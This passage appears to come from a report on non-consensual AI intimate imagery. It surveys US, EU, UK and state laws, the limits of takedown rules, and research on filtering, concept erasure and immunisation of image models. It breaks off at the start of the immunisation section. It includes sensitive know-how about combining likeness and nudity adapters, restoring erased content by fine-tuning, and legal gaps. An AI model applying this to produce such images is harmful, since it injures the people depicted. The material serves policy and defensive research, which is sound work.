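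Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned the use of AI systems to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban may not cover private individuals, although Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary on a Swedish free-expression site, reads it as covering them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, applies it to a "deployer" who uses a system for that purpose. The original act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, and the amendment did not change that definition. Someone who uses AI at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude image for himself could therefore fall outside the ban, although his country's criminal law may still apply.

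### Publishing a picture

The TAKE IT DOWN Act calls a fake intimate image a "digital forgery". Publishing one of an adult is a crime if the person shown did not consent to publication, the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and what the image shows is neither a matter of public concern nor something the person had voluntarily exposed in public or commercially. Consent to the making of an image does not count as consent to its publication. The maximum sentence for publishing a forgery is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor and the publisher meant to humiliate them or arouse someone. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor.

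Some of this wording fits generated images badly. A forgery has to be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" when a reasonable person views it as a whole. A defendant might argue that a large "AI-generated" label takes a picture outside the definition, even though the woman in it has lost control of her likeness with or without the label. A court could answer that the label is not part of the depiction. Adult performers face the argument that they had already exposed themselves commercially. But a fake scene never happened, so the better reading is surely that the performer never exposed what it shows.

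*President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (law firm Latham & Watkins, 2025) concludes that the criminal offences appear to target users who post images, not platforms. Posting an adapter isn't an offence under the Act because the file isn't a visual depiction of anyone, though an uploader who adds a nude preview picture commits the offence by posting that picture. A prosecutor could try to argue that the uploader helped a downloader commit the crime, but would normally have to prove that the uploader intended to help. That is difficult when hundreds of strangers have downloaded the file and some wanted a fantasy portrait.

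After a conviction, the court must order the offender to forfeit personal property used to commit the offence. This could include the computer and any adapter stored on it, but not copies of the adapter that other people hold.

### What a host has to remove

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms a year, until 19 May 2026, to set up a removal process. Anyone shown in an intimate image, real or fake, can now send a signed request identifying where the image is and stating that they believe in good faith it is non-consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove any known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty, including against nonprofits.

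The duty applies to public sites that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content, and to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. Civitai easily fits this definition because people post pictures there. Hugging Face is a harder case because its users mostly upload models and data. The U.S. Congress listed messages, videos, images, games and audio files as examples of user content, but the list isn't exhaustive.

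Even on a site that the Act covers, a woman can only demand the removal of images. If the preview pictures on an adapter's page are decent, she has nothing to report. Anyone with the adapter can also generate a new picture, and because it isn't an identical copy of the old one, she has to find it and send another request.

EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing deepfake pornography. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) criticise this and contrast it with the United States and the United Kingdom, where newly enacted rules require removal within 48 hours. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

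"Associated with" is a broad term here. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated images of themselves online at the time, while 22 appeared on what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, where a page about a named politician links to an undressing app beside her biography or portrait. Such a page may contain no fake images, so a rule about removing images doesn't help her, and it wouldn't help with an adapter either.

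Regulators can also act against the host. In July 2026, after AI Forensics had tested undressing requests on Hugging Face's models, France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). A referral asks regulators to act but does not establish that anyone broke the law, and Bouchaud and Semenzin had said they drew no legal conclusions. The EU's ban on undressing tools did not yet apply.

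When the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply, the European Commission first questioned companies better known than Hugging Face. It asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of such apps, according to its 2 December announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose strongest duties apply only to the largest services.

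### Offering a tool that undresses people

The EU ban was a late addition to a bill meant to simplify the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The member states' governments added it to their negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament made a similar proposal. Grok's flood of sexualised pictures came between the Commission's proposal and these additions, and probably had a lot to do with them. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the governments on 29 June.

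A company or person who puts an AI system on the EU market can break the ban in two ways. They can offer a system whose intended purpose is to make these images, or they can offer a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such images without the user having to make a "significant technical modification".

The regulation's introductory notes give examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and watching for abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce the likelihood of producing them. A system intended for sexual images of real people must also be distributed with a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. This legal requirement resembles the consent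 check that a hosting site could apply to adapters.

Many of the Hugging Face demos that AI Forensics examined in June would probably fail this test if their authors still offered them unchanged in the EU, because hardly any had a filter. Each demo's author is the person most likely to be responsible, even if the demo is free. Hugging Face's responsibility is less clear, since it supplies the computers but didn't build the demos.

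The European Union's ban, nicknamed the nudifier ban, applies only to realistic pictures that show intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. It excludes partial nudity that doesn't reveal intimate parts, although many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok showed women in bikinis. It also excludes pictures altered to remove a woman's hijab, if they reveal nothing else, and pictures of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies.

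Violations can cost up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, the week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

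Minnesota passed a similar law a few months earlier, and xAI, the company behind Grok, soon challenged it in court. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page from a site that tracks such lawsuits, describes a ban on technology that generates a realistic "intimate part" not in the original image, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts speech because of its content and covers too much speech.

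The trial judge refused to suspend the law, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported on 4 September that the state could start fining companies. The judge found that the balance of interests weighed "heavily in favor of the state", according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. But the ruling was based mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay of about three months after the law passed, and it did not settle the free-speech question. A month later, an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported.

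Even if the law survives, it may not cover likeness adapters. A comparison with "the original image" makes sense for an editing tool, which starts from someone's photograph, but an adapter generates a new picture, so there is no original to compare it with.

California's AB 621, signed in October 2025, allows lawsuits against companies that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate, for example by continuing to supply them after receiving evidence of what they do. This could affect payment processors and cloud providers. A general model-hosting site is a less obvious target, because making pornography isn't its main purpose.

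In December 2025, the UK government promised to ban undressing tools, and in January 2026 it said it would do so through its Crime and Policing Bill. It later used the same bill for the 48-hour removal rule. Shultz and colleagues describe that rule as enacted, so the ban on tools has probably passed too, although new offences in British acts often take effect months after the act passes. A ban on undressing tools would not obviously cover an adapter made to show an actress in ordinary clothes.

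### Publishing a file of weights

Stan argued in July 2026 that the EU ban would miss the point because the tools don't need to be apps and were already on Hugging Face. This is partly right, because a file of weights may not count as an AI system, but whatever it is called, a demo that runs on a web page does.

The ban applies to AI "systems", and the original AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other parts, such as a user interface. An adapter is even further from being a system, since it doesn't work without a base model. Alexandersson thinks that someone who turns a general model into a finished undressing system can fall under the ban, but that it is not obvious whether the ban also covers distributing the weights alone.

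The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but the law firm Paul Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* notes that the exemption does not cover prohibited practices. The wording of the ban does help developers of open-weight models, because whether it applies depends on how much work the user has to do.

If training an adapter counts as a "significant technical modification", the developer of a base model is not responsible for what the model does after someone else trains it to reproduce a new face. This is a natural reading of the phrase, because training changes the weights the model effectively uses. But the training is quick, and loading a finished adapter takes seconds. A regulator could reasonably say that a program with a button for loading adapters makes the result foreseeable without any modification. The company behind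 the program, rather than the developer of the base model, would then be responsible.

Adapters are especially awkward for this law because a user can combine an innocent-looking likeness adapter with somebody else's nudity adapter. The ban would probably apply as follows:

| What someone does in the EU | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Publishes the likeness adapter | Probably not: it isn't a system, and its stated purpose isn't sexual |
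| Publishes the nudity adapter | Unclear: it isn't a system and depicts nobody in particular |
| Runs a website where visitors can combine the two | Probably, unless the site has adequate safeguards |
| Combines them at home for personal use | Probably not, because of the definition of a deployer |

The website operator is the easiest to regulate and also the easiest to avoid, since people can run everything on their own computers.

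Legislation can cover model files themselves. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Its definition of a generator included information in electronic form, which is broad enough to cover an adapter. Because possession is enough, the police would not have to find an image or prove that the owner ever ran the file. But the rule covers a kind of content that is always illegal. A likeness adapter can have lawful uses, so an equivalent rule for adults would have to distinguish an adapter licensed by a performer from one a stranger made without her permission.

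The NO FAKES bill, which members of the US Congress reintroduced in April 2025, aims to do that by requiring permission. It would give people a right over realistic digital replicas of their face and voice, sexual or not, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. It would also create liability for distributing a product or service designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of particular, identified people. That description fits a likeness adapter better than those in any of the laws above, although a court would still have to accept that a free file is a product. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Denmark's government also proposed a right over one's likeness in 2025, but its proposal covered the sharing of imitations, not of the files that produce them.

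### Who should answer for a general-purpose tool?

The case for holding suppliers responsible starts with the limits of removing pictures after they are shared. A victim must find and report each picture, often after her classmates or colleagues have seen it, while a supplier can make a whole category of pictures harder to produce. When the ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm "is not nearly enough".

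Shultz and colleagues want to extend the ban to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve, and suggest a British-style liability for "failure to prevent". Under the UK's Bribery Act, for instance, a company is liable when someone acting on its behalf pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. This model fits a hosting site less well, because its users are not acting on its behalf. Still, a host can act quickly when a supplier insists, as Civitai did when it removed its likeness adapters with its card payments at stake.

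Civitai's case also illustrates the main objection, since its ban covered models made with the subject's consent. A company that faces a large penalty for allowing too much and none for blocking too much will tend to block lawful material as well. Under Minnesota's penalties, if each image counted as a violation, a thousand images would cost a company $500 million. An image service might respond by refusing all nudity, including medical illustrations and pictures an adult requests of herself.

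Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, objects even to the American removal rule, calling the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" while accepting that non-consensual imagery is a serious, gendered harm. That is a strong phrase for a rule about intimate images, but the incentives do favor removal. The Act protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith, punishes one that leaves unlawful material up, and gives the person who posted the material no way to appeal. With 48 hours to decide, a small site will often find it safest to delete material before establishing whether it is lawful.

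The EU ban is less open to this criticism. The EU defends it as "closely tailored", since it covers only realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented and requires reasonable rather than perfect measures from general-purpose providers. The EU also says the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images.

Researchers also have some freedom to test safeguards. For child abuse material, the regulation mentions lawful testing as a possible defence under national law. It has no similar passage for images of adults, but testers can use invented faces, as AI Forensics did, or consenting volunteers.

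How far a duty of care makes sense depends mostly on what the supplier can still control. Someone who builds an undressing tool has little reason to object to such a duty, and a company that runs a general model on its own servers can add filters and correct its mistakes. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release. The regulation partly allows for this by making open-source release a factor in which corrective measures are reasonable, but it doesn't specify how much developers must do beforehand. Few open image models may qualify if "adequate" means that a safeguard has to withstand determined users, but a filter that users can switch off might be enough if developers only have to do what others in the field do. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments on them until 8 January 2027.

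## Can developers remove a person or sexual content from a model before release?

Users of an open-weight model can switch off filters on prompts or finished pictures, so its developer has two main options before release. The developer can filter certain pictures out of the training data, or use concept erasure, which changes the trained weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen person or type of content.

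Either method can target the person or the sexual content. An abusive image needs both, so removing one would be enough to prevent such images if the removal lasted.

### Leaving pictures out of the training data

Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from a collection of about five billion, too many to check by hand, so software has to sort them. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 automatic detectors on finding every picture that contains a child. On one dataset, the best detector found 94 percent of them but also flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. In a collection of billions, the missed 6 percent would amount to millions of pictures.

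Removing only abusive pictures would achieve little, because an image model can combine things that never appeared together in training. If it was trained on clothed celebrities and nude strangers, it may be able to draw a nude celebrity. Developers therefore have to remove one of these two kinds of picture entirely. Creţu and colleagues mention an early research model whose developers removed every picture of a person and then couldn't get it to draw people. That would prevent a lot of abuse, but few people want a general image model with this limitation.

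Filtering can also make a model worse at drawing things that developers didn't mean to remove. After Creţu and colleagues filtered out pictures of children, one of their models became worse at drawing playgrounds.

A developer who finds a mistake in the filter has to train the model again. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developer filtered out adult pictures, took about 150,000 hours of processor time. Erasure takes far less because it starts from a finished model.

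### Training a model to avoid a name

An image model can predict the noise in a picture with or without a caption, and the difference between the two predictions is the caption's effect. Image programs normally amplify this difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, ESD, that reverses the difference to steer the model away from a concept. ESD needs only a short description of the concept, such as a person's name, and no photographs.

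The method uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen, with weights $\theta^*$, while training changes the weights $\theta$ of the other. The copy in training produces a partly finished picture $x_t$ from the caption $c$. The frozen copy guesses the noise in that picture twice, with and without the caption, and the two guesses give a target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\right]$$

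The bracket holds what the name adds to the picture, and $\eta$ sets how far to move in the opposite direction. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which uses ESD for comparison, gives the loss that training then reduces:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\rVert^2\,\right]$$

This is the ordinary training loss, except that the new target replaces the true static. Once the loss is small, a prompt containing the name steers the generated image away from that person's face.

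The result depends on which weights the developer trains. Changing only the cross-attention layers, which connect words to the picture, mainly affects prompts that contain the name, so it suits removing a person or a painter's style. Changing the other layers affects every prompt, so it suits removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. But this also damages more of what the developer wants to keep. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style this way, other painters' styles also lost some of their features.

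### Changing what a name means in one calculation

The second form of erasure requires no training. In a cross-attention layer, a matrix $W$ converts the numbers that represent a word, $c_i$, into numbers that the rest of the layer uses. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, look for a new matrix $W'$ that treats the unwanted word as the old matrix treated a harmless one, $c_i^*$. To erase an actor, for example, the harmless word could be "celebrity", the replacement that the benchmark *EMMA* (2025) uses for famous people. The new matrix should also leave a list of other words alone:

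$$\min_{W'} \sum_{c_i \in E}\lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^*\rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of words to erase and $P$ the list to preserve. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line through points, so it has an exact solution:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{E} Wc_i^*c_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} Wc_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_ic_i^{\top} + \sum_{P} c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

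A computer can work this out in less than a minute, but long lists of names can cause errors. The matrix has a fixed number of entries, and each extra name adds another constraint on them. When the constraints conflict, the solution spreads the error over all the words, including those it was supposed to preserve.

Gandikota and colleagues measured this with artists' names. They used FID, a common measure of picture quality that is lower when generated pictures are more like real ones. The original model scored 14.5. After they erased 100 artists it scored 15.1, but after 500 it scored 72.4, which means that ordinary pictures had become much worse.

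### Erasing a hundred celebrities

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test of removing people from a model. They chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew so well that face-recognition software nearly always identified them correctly, then tried to erase 100 and keep the other 100.

MACE combines closed-form editing with training. Information about a name leaks into the other words of a prompt, so MACE first edits the model's matrices to stop those words from revealing the person. It then trains a separate LoRA adapter, the kind of file people also use to add a face, to weaken the model's response to each celebrity's name. A final calculation merges all the adapters into the model.

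Shared names made the task harder, because erasing one man called Bill could also damage the pictures of another. Lu and colleagues reasoned that a model first draws a vague face that could belong to almost anyone, and settles on a particular person later. They therefore concentrated the training on the later steps. A simpler version of the method, without this change and with plain averaging of the adapters, shows how much these details matter:

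| Version of the model | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Simpler version of MACE | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Full MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The simpler version erased its targets almost perfectly, but it also ruined most of the faces it was supposed to keep. A developer who reported only the erasure results could make it look like the better method.

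Even a recognition rate of 4.3 percent leaves room for misuse. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-r)^n$$

With $r = 0.043$, that chance reaches 95 percent after about 70 pictures. The calculation assumes that all 100 celebrities were equally well hidden, which is unlikely.

The method's overall score also fell as the number of erased people rose from 10 to 100, and Lu and colleagues warn that this could be a problem when erasing thousands. Wagner and Cetinic's list of people with likeness adapters on Civitai had 8,243 names.

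### Newer models and similar faces

Lu and colleagues worked with a 2022 model, and their method doesn't work on every newer design. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes the method as computationally intensive and unusable on autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece instead of by removing noise.

*GEM* (2026) tested removal on Flux, though on a much smaller scale. It covered two public figures, removed one at a time, with 100 generated pictures per test. In the result it highlights, software still detected the erased person in two pictures, and three other political figures remained recognisable 90 percent of the time on average. With ESD, that average was about 83 percent. Another method removed its target completely but left the other three recognisable only 31 percent of the time.

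Removing one person from a model can easily alter others, because the model draws everyone's eyes and mouth with largely the same weights. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) tries to separate what is specific to one person from what all faces share. When its method erased one film star, it changed pictures of another much less than an earlier method did, with an FID of 5.9 instead of 13.1. The comparison used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as a reference, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on Flux.

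Erasing one person from a model should be most likely to alter the faces of people who resemble them. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) therefore chose pairs of celebrities whose generated pictures were similar, such as two footballers, and measured how much erasing one changed the other's face. Several earlier methods changed it more than the new one did. But the researchers chose the pairs by comparing whole pictures. Two people may have counted as similar partly because they wore the same kind of clothes, and a test on siblings would be harder.

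Pictures of two people pose a related difficulty because the model has to hide one person and leave the other alone. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that most existing methods either changed the whole picture or failed to hide the target. Its own method did better overall, though an older one was sometimes slightly better at preserving the second person.

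*Unlearn in Context* (2026) removed ten celebrities at once, far fewer than the hundred in the 2024 test. It checked the result on 2,000 pictures and on 1,500 prompts for subjects that should have stayed the same, and it reports better erasure and better preservation than earlier methods.

### People the model never knew

Better erasure would do little for most private people, because the model can't generate their faces to begin with. For a film star, the bracketed term in ESD's equation contains her face, which the method can subtract. If a private woman wasn't in the training data, the term contains only what the model associates with a name like hers, perhaps a sex and a likely nationality. Subtracting that would steer the model away from women with similar names without protecting her.

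Erasing a person from a base model removes information about their appearance, but someone who trains a likeness adapter on photographs of that person supplies that information again.

Famous people have more to gain from being removed from a model, but fine-tuning can restore erased concepts. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) found that restoring an erased art style was essentially the same as fine-tuning an ordinary model.

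Creţu and colleagues came close to testing the private person's case. They trained some models from scratch on a full dataset and others on a version of it with most pictures of children removed. They then fine-tuned both kinds on photographs of three child actors who had become famous after the datasets were collected. Before fine-tuning, none of the models could draw these children from their names. Afterwards, five raters viewed harmless generated pictures of the children wearing glasses and rated, on a seven-point scale, how confident they were that each picture showed the right child.

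Filtering most children out of the training data made no significant difference to likeness scores. The filtered models scored slightly higher, by 0.16 points on one dataset and 0.31 on the other, which could easily be chance. The margins of error suggest that any loss of likeness was smaller than about 0.2 points. The study was small, with three children and five raters, but if filtering had made it much harder to learn a new child's face, the scores should have visibly dropped.

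The team also simulated a perfect filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a cartoon creature invented after the model was trained, so none of the training pictures could have shown it. No prompt they tried produced the creature. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed it wearing glasses. A private person is likewise absent from the base model's training data, and fine-tuning can easily add them.

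*IREU* (2026) adapts identity unlearning to models that work from a single photograph. It changes the part of the model that processes the photograph, so that the model replaces a listed person's face with an invented one. In principle, this could protect someone who wasn't in the model's training data. But she would have to give the developer photographs of herself before release, and people who didn't know about the scheme would get no protection. The developer would also need to keep other faces intact, which becomes harder as the list grows.

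Identity erasure still helps against the simplest misuse, where someone types a famous name into an unmodified model. Kamachee and colleagues note that people who misused the first Stable Diffusion models for intimate images mostly targeted celebrities, until adapters made it easy to add other people.

### Is sexual content a better target?

Removing sexual content has an advantage over removing identities because the developer doesn't need to know whom to protect, and nobody has to submit a photograph. A base model that can't draw nudity can't draw a classmate nude, even with an adapter that reproduces her likeness well. The same change protects both film stars and private people.

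A single added file can undo the removal of sexual content for everyone. An adapter trained on pictures of consenting adult performers could restore nudity, and other people could combine it with any likeness adapter. Restoring identities, by contrast, requires photographs of each new person. How much removing sexual content helps therefore depends on how well these adapters restore it and how quickly people share them.

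Before anyone adds such a file, erasure can greatly reduce nudity. Researchers often measure this by running 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures and using software to look for exposed body parts. In their paper on ESD, Gandikota and colleagues found such parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 417 from the filtered version 2.0, so filtering had cut the number by about half.

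Lu and colleagues ran the same prompts with version 2.1 and found a smaller difference, with 743 exposed parts for version 1.4 and 586 for 2.1. These totals are misleading, however, because more than half of the 743 were armpits, bellies and feet. Counting only female breasts and genitals gives a better idea:

| Model | Female breasts and genitals detected | Change from 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 284 | – |
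| Stable Diffusion 2.1, trained on filtered data | 186 | −35% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 after MACE | 18 | −94% |

On this test, erasing a few sexual terms from a finished model worked far better than training a new one on filtered data. But the test measures only what a model produces from prompts. Erasure may hide an ability that is still in the weights, whereas a model trained on well-filtered data never learned it. The effect of filtering could therefore last longer under fine-tuning, even if it looks weaker at first. Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter missed a lot of sexual content, so its results don't show what a thorough filter could do.

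### Why version 1.5 outlived version 2.0

The Stable Diffusion family also provides evidence about what people do with a filtered model. Stability AI released the 1.x models between August and October 2022, after training on web pictures that included pornography. Version 2.0 followed in November, after the company had tried to remove adult content from the training data. The next major model, SDXL, came out in July 2023 with a technical report that gave no details about sexual content in the training data.

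Kamachee and colleagues counted what people had made with each family on Civitai. They compared models tagged as sexual with ordinary ones, and searched for images with three common terms for nudity:

| Family | Sexual models | Sexual models per ordinary model | Image search hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | More than 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 128 |
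| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | At least 300,000 |

The number of sexual models fell by a factor of about 200 from 1.x to 2.x, but most of that drop came from a general loss of interest rather than from filtering. Dividing the first column by the second gives roughly 76,000 ordinary models for 1.x and 930 for 2.x, a fall by a factor of about 80. The ratio of sexual to ordinary models fell by a factor of only 2.5.

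The filter may have driven people away from version 2.0. One Reddit user wrote that it was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content", and others made similar complaints. But version 2.0 also had a different text encoder, the part that converts the prompt into numbers, and users found the new version worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists. Lu and colleagues describe its ordinary pictures as poorer than those of earlier versions, so people who only wanted landscapes also had reason to stay with 1.5.

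Users could easily stay with version 1.5 because it remained available. Of the 30 most downloaded adapters that Wagner and Cetinic found on Civitai in January 2025, at least 22 were for version 1.5, more than two years after its release. Older files had more time to collect downloads, so this overstates the model's popularity by then. Even so, it shows that a safer successor helps little when people can keep using the older model and have many files that work only with it.

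The Civitai counts also don't measure how much abuse version 2.0 prevented. Someone who gave up on it could make the same images with 1.5, and later with SDXL. Total abuse would fall only if the filtered model were good enough that people didn't want to switch.

### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues argue more broadly that developers' choices predict misuse, and that video models are repeating the history of image models. They selected ten families of open-weight video models, each with a version downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the month before 8 October 2025. They then measured how often each family appeared in ordinary and sexual settings, using three general and three sexual Reddit communities, Civitai, and an archive of Civitai models.

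For each family they calculated its share of the sexual results and its share of the ordinary ones. If a model has 40 percent of the sexual results and 16 percent of the ordinary ones, people use it disproportionately for sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues identified four such families. In the table, the sexual share comes first and the ordinary share second:

| Family | Reddit search hits | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
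|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | No data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |

The results clearly support the claim that a few models dominate. Wan, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for nearly all the sexual videos on Civitai, but also nearly all the ordinary ones, so its lead there mostly reflects general popularity. Only Wan had a larger share of sexual content than of ordinary content on all three measures, while HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each did on one.

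Search hits are also a rough way to count. "Mochi" and "Cosmos", the names of two other model families in the study, are ordinary words, so some results may have had nothing to do with the models. Sexual content also isn't the same as abuse. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that much of it may show invented characters or cartoons. They used it as a stand-in for abusive videos because searching for those directly would raise legal and ethical problems.

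They conclude from this evidence and the Stable Diffusion history that a company contributes to foreseeable harm if it trains a realistic video model without effective filtering and releases the weights without adequate safeguards. This is plausible, since a model that draws nudity well from the start saves users work. But the video data can't establish that filtering caused the difference. People who make sexual videos want realistic movement and consistent faces, as other users do, and will tend to choose the best model their computer can run. Comparing shares corrects for overall popularity, but not for qualities that matter more in sexual videos than in others, such as realistic skin.

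Wan is hard to reconcile with the argument that weak filters cause heavy sexual use. Alibaba's technical report says that the company filtered inappropriate content from all the training data, yet Wan became the leading model for sexual videos. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the filter was weak, which may well be right. But if they infer this from Wan's heavy sexual use, Wan can't also be evidence for the argument. Researchers could avoid this circularity by testing all ten models before any fine-tuning, giving each the same prompts and counting how often nudity appears, as they have done for image models.

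Wagner and Cetinic argue that better training data for base models has a limited effect on the harm from personalised files, because users fine-tune on small, mostly undisclosed collections of their own. Creţu and colleagues go further and conclude that current methods of filtering pictures of children out of training data offer no protection for open-weight models. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can teach a filtered model to produce sexual content, but expect the extra work to stop some people.

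The disagreement is mainly about which users matter. Creţu and colleagues asked what a person with modest resources could do, and found that the filter barely hindered them. Kamachee and colleagues looked at what large numbers of people chose. A filter that barely hinders a person with modest resources could still reduce misuse among people who never fine-tune anything, unless a better unfiltered model is easily available.

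### What developers say about their safeguards

Kamachee and colleagues also checked what the developers of the ten video families had published, and wrote to all of them. Only the team behind CogVideoX replied, saying briefly that it had used some filtering and some tests for sexual content. Including that reply, the team found:

| Safeguard | Families with any mention of it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual content from training data | 2 of 10 |
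| Erasing abilities or resisting later changes | 0 of 10 |
| Testing for sexual content | 2 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Banning non-consensual intimate images in the licence | 5 of 10 |

Licence terms were the most common safeguard and the weakest, because they can't stop someone from running a model at home. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections forbidding such images, yet the model had the largest share of sexual search hits on Reddit. Some developers may have done more than they published, especially as the team read only English-language reports, but outsiders can't check work that a company doesn't disclose.

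The survey covered video models, so it doesn't show how much the developers of recent open image models disclose. As with video models, an outsider could learn little from a statement that a company "filtered inappropriate content" without knowing what the company counted as inappropriate, what share of it the filter caught and how much of it the finished model could still generate.

Developers may soon have stronger reasons to keep such records. An Arkansas law from April 2025 lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The EU's ban on undressing tools also refers to reasonable safeguards, and a developer without test results would struggle to show that it had any.

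Kamachee and colleagues recommend releasing a model in stages. A company can first offer the model on its own servers, watch how people try to misuse it, and correct the weights before publishing them. It can also offer fine-tuning there to find out what customers want to add. Staged release takes time and money that a university group may not have, and competitors may publish first, but it lets the developer correct mistakes while still controlling every copy.

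The most informative test before release would be to fine-tune the model as an abuser might, using invented faces or consenting adults, and measure how much of the removed content comes back. Testing only the finished model with prompts would miss this, and much of the misuse involves altered versions. None of the ten video developers mentioned running such a test.

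## Can released weights be made to resist training on a person's face?

A developer who fine-tunes a model before release to test whether removed content comes back can also keep adjusting the model until that fine-tuning fails. Researchers call this immunisation, and its aim is to make later fine-tuning towards a chosen harm work badly. Because immunisation is supposed to stop a model from learning something new, it could in principle protect a private person whom the model has never seen, whereas concept erasure can only remove what the model already draws.

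### Training against a simulated fine-tuner

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, introduced the idea for text-to-image models. They treat immunisation as a problem with two levels. On the inner level, a simulated fine-tuner does its best to teach the model a forbidden subject. On the outer level, the developer looks for weights that keep ordinary pictures good and still make the fine-tuner fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{target}}(\theta,\phi^*)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}L_{\text{target}}(\theta,\phi)$$

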